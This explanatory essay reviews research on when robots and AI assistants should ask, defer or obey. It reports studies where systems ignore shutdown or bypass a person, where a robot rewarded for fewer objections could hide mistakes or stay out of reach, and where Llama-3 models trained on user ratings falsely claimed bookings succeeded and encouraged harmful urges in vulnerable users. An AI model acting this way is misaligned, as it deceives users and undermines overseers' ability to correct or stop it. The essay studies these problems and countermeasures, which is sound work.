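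Dong and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of asking only when a system's confidence falls below a set level. A robot with a 90% threshold would not ask here, because it is 95% confident the objection is mild. In tests with language models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

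The idea is much older than these models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from the text of an email whether the reader wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar if it was high. Users could set the two thresholds. A robot's owner could similarly choose how readily it stops or asks, which would avoid having to guess how much an interruption inconveniences them.

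Asking makes less sense when people can easily correct a mistake afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares asking first with acting and being corrected later. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. In a household planning test without such corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The case for asking first is strongest when a mistake would do permanent damage, such as spilling coffee on a laptop, because a later correction can't undo it.

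*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several tasks. A question about one task takes up the person's attention, which another task may need, but the system can do other work while it waits for the answer.

The robot can stop or ask a question without permanently changing its objective. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot may need a series of corrections before it can tell that none of its explanations fits them all. A cautious robot could keep the mug away from the laptop for the rest of this trip, and change its objective permanently only when an answer or later corrections support the same explanation. The strength of disapproval matters more for the permanent change than for stopping, because it determines how much speed or convenience the robot should give up to avoid repeating the mistake.

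### Why an uncertain robot gains from an off switch

These calculations assume that the robot has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when that is true. The robot in the game can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know U.

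Suppose a robot believes there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person who knows the plan's true value will allow it if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

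A rational person's decision to switch the robot off shows that U is below 0, which is enough information for the robot to stop without estimating how far below.

The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once as long as they are wrong less than a third of the time. But if the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting is worse once the person is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time. A robot certain of U would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose if the person ever made a mistake.

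Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. So the robot has the most reason to wait when it is very unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the plan's value.

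Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful plans.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without this assumption, in which an assistant has code to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, but only the assistant knows which system the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code written for the old system gains 3 on that system and loses 1 on the new one. Running code written for the new system gains 5 on that system,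 but crashes the old one and loses 5.

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the person does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average of (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares the person's aims can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the person a little more information, or allowing only limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

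A system may also be wrong about what it should value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, to show that a system with an error in its model of human rewards may ignore an instruction to shut down. In one of the paper's games, this happens 5% of the time with a loss of 50, so it lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the system's maximum gain of 2.

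### When obedience is costly

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should sometimes disobey. Suppose someone always wants a mug carried low but gives the wrong order one time in ten. A robot that follows every order will carry the mug too high that often, but one that has learned what the person wants can ignore the mistake. The paper proves that, if a robot's model of the person is right, acting on its best inference about what they want does at least as well on average as always obeying, and better if the person's mistakes ever lead it to depart from an order.

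The more mistakes people make, the more a robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement. But those mistakes also make their orders noisier evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn when to ignore an order.

The benefit can disappear if the robot's model leaves something out. For example, if a person ordered the mug higher because a child had put a hand on the table, a robot with no feature for hands would treat that sensible order as a slip. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

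Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) even if it estimates that other actions would be better, and checks whether each order would be the best choice under some set of preferences it can represent. If too many orders fail this check, the robot treats its model as probably wrong and keeps obeying. If it also made smaller updates from pushes it couldn't explain well, as in Bobu and colleagues' method, it could do what the person asked without drawing firm conclusions from the request.

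The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, and three of the same researchers worked on both. Deferring is a good choice when the robot is unsure and the person is competent, and a worse one as the robot's model improves and the person makes more mistakes. Milli and colleagues still recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, because models of what people want are bound to be incomplete. That advice is most convincing for a request to stop, because the harm from stopping is usually small and predictable. It is less convincing when obeying could do serious harm, as when a child switches a moving car to manual control.

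### An arm that yields when someone disagrees

A robot can comply by degrees. van der Spaa, Franzese and colleagues (2022), in *Disagreement-Aware Variable Impedance Control for Online Learning of Physical Human-Robot Cooperation Tasks*, built a controller that makes a robot arm easier to move while someone is resisting it. It treats any outside force above a threshold as disagreement and lowers the arm's stiffness at a constant rate:

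change in stiffness per second = maximum stiffness ÷ transition time

The arm's maximum stiffness is 600 newtons per metre. If the transition time is one second, a push lasting half a second lowers the stiffness to 300. If the person then lets go, the stiffness rises again, so a brief accidental bump doesn't give them control of the arm. If they keep pushing for the full second, the stiffness reaches zero and they can move the arm freely.

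The arm's response depends on how long a push lasts and whether its force exceeds a threshold. Above that threshold, pushing twice as hard doesn't make the arm yield any faster. The controller also treats a push in the direction the arm is already moving as disagreement, even though the person may just want to hurry it up.

The arm can yield to a person without learning from it. It adds a new point to its route only when the person holds it still in an unfamiliar place for a quarter of a second, and it vibrates to signal the addition. When the person guides it near a point it has already learned, it starts moving towards that point, and the person can either let it continue or resist if they want to go elsewhere.

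Five people, from beginners to experts, taught the arm to move a cup between coasters. The researchers asked them to disagree with it in several ways, such as stopping it partway or sending it to a new place. All five could teach it, but the less experienced users had more trouble. They tended to let go in surprise when the arm started moving by itself, and the arm treated this as approval. Some users found the controller intuitive, and another comment was that a button would make it clearer when the arm was accepting a demonstration.

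The test had only five participants and didn't compare the controller with another, so it shows only that the method can work. It didn't measure how strongly anyone disagreed, but the controller can comply without knowing this, because the person can keep pushing until the arm gives way.

### Rewarding a system for fewer objections

A system may have a different aim if its training rewards it for receiving fewer or milder objections. Luo and colleagues' robot, for example, loses a point whenever someone steps in. It can avoid the penalty by doing the task better, but also by making its mistakes harder to see or making itself harder to stop.

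If a robot learned to work out of reach, so that the person had to cross the room to stop it as in the earlier example, its average penalty would fall from 0.73 to 0.27 even though it spilled just as much coffee. Making the penalty proportional to the strength of each objection wouldn't remove this incentive, and it would also reward the robot for getting people to object more quietly. Without calibration, the robot would also receive smaller penalties for mistakes around people who are frail or polite.

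In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of behaviour in language models. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, talk users out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.

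In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and some gave it good ratings when it encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating, or a test on typical users, could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training.

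The countermeasures helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the assistant then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

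These experiments show what the incentive can produce, but not how often it would do so among real users. Language models supplied all the ratings, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that, in a commercial chat system, models trained to predict users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as direct training rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, and tended not to rate early clarifying questions. The predicted ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions. A system trained on them could learn to stop asking people what they want, even when asking would be the best choice.

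### Keeping the signal without the incentive

CharacterFlywheel now uses the predicted ratings as extra scores for ranking candidate answers instead of as a direct reward. This probably weakens the incentive to please people but doesn't remove it, because pleasing answers still rank higher. Relying on AI judges instead would lose information, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that they often miss improvements that came from users' complaints.

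Another option is to collect ratings later. Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded a false claim of a booking because they couldn't see the error. If they had given their ratings after turning up at the airport, lying would have been a poor strategy. Showing people a record of what the system did could help in the same way, as long as the system can't edit it.

Researchers have also tried to remove a system's reasons for avoiding intervention. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already tries to serve the person, which is hard to achieve. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it would accept being shut down or changed.

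Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an earlier approach by Orseau and Armstrong, in which some learning methods can learn to behave as if nobody had ever interrupted them. A robot trained this way has no reason to prevent interruptions, but it also learns nothing from them about what people dislike. A designer could recover some of that information by using a separate model to analyse the interventions. People would then review the model's conclusions, along with a record of what the robot did, before changing the robot's objective.
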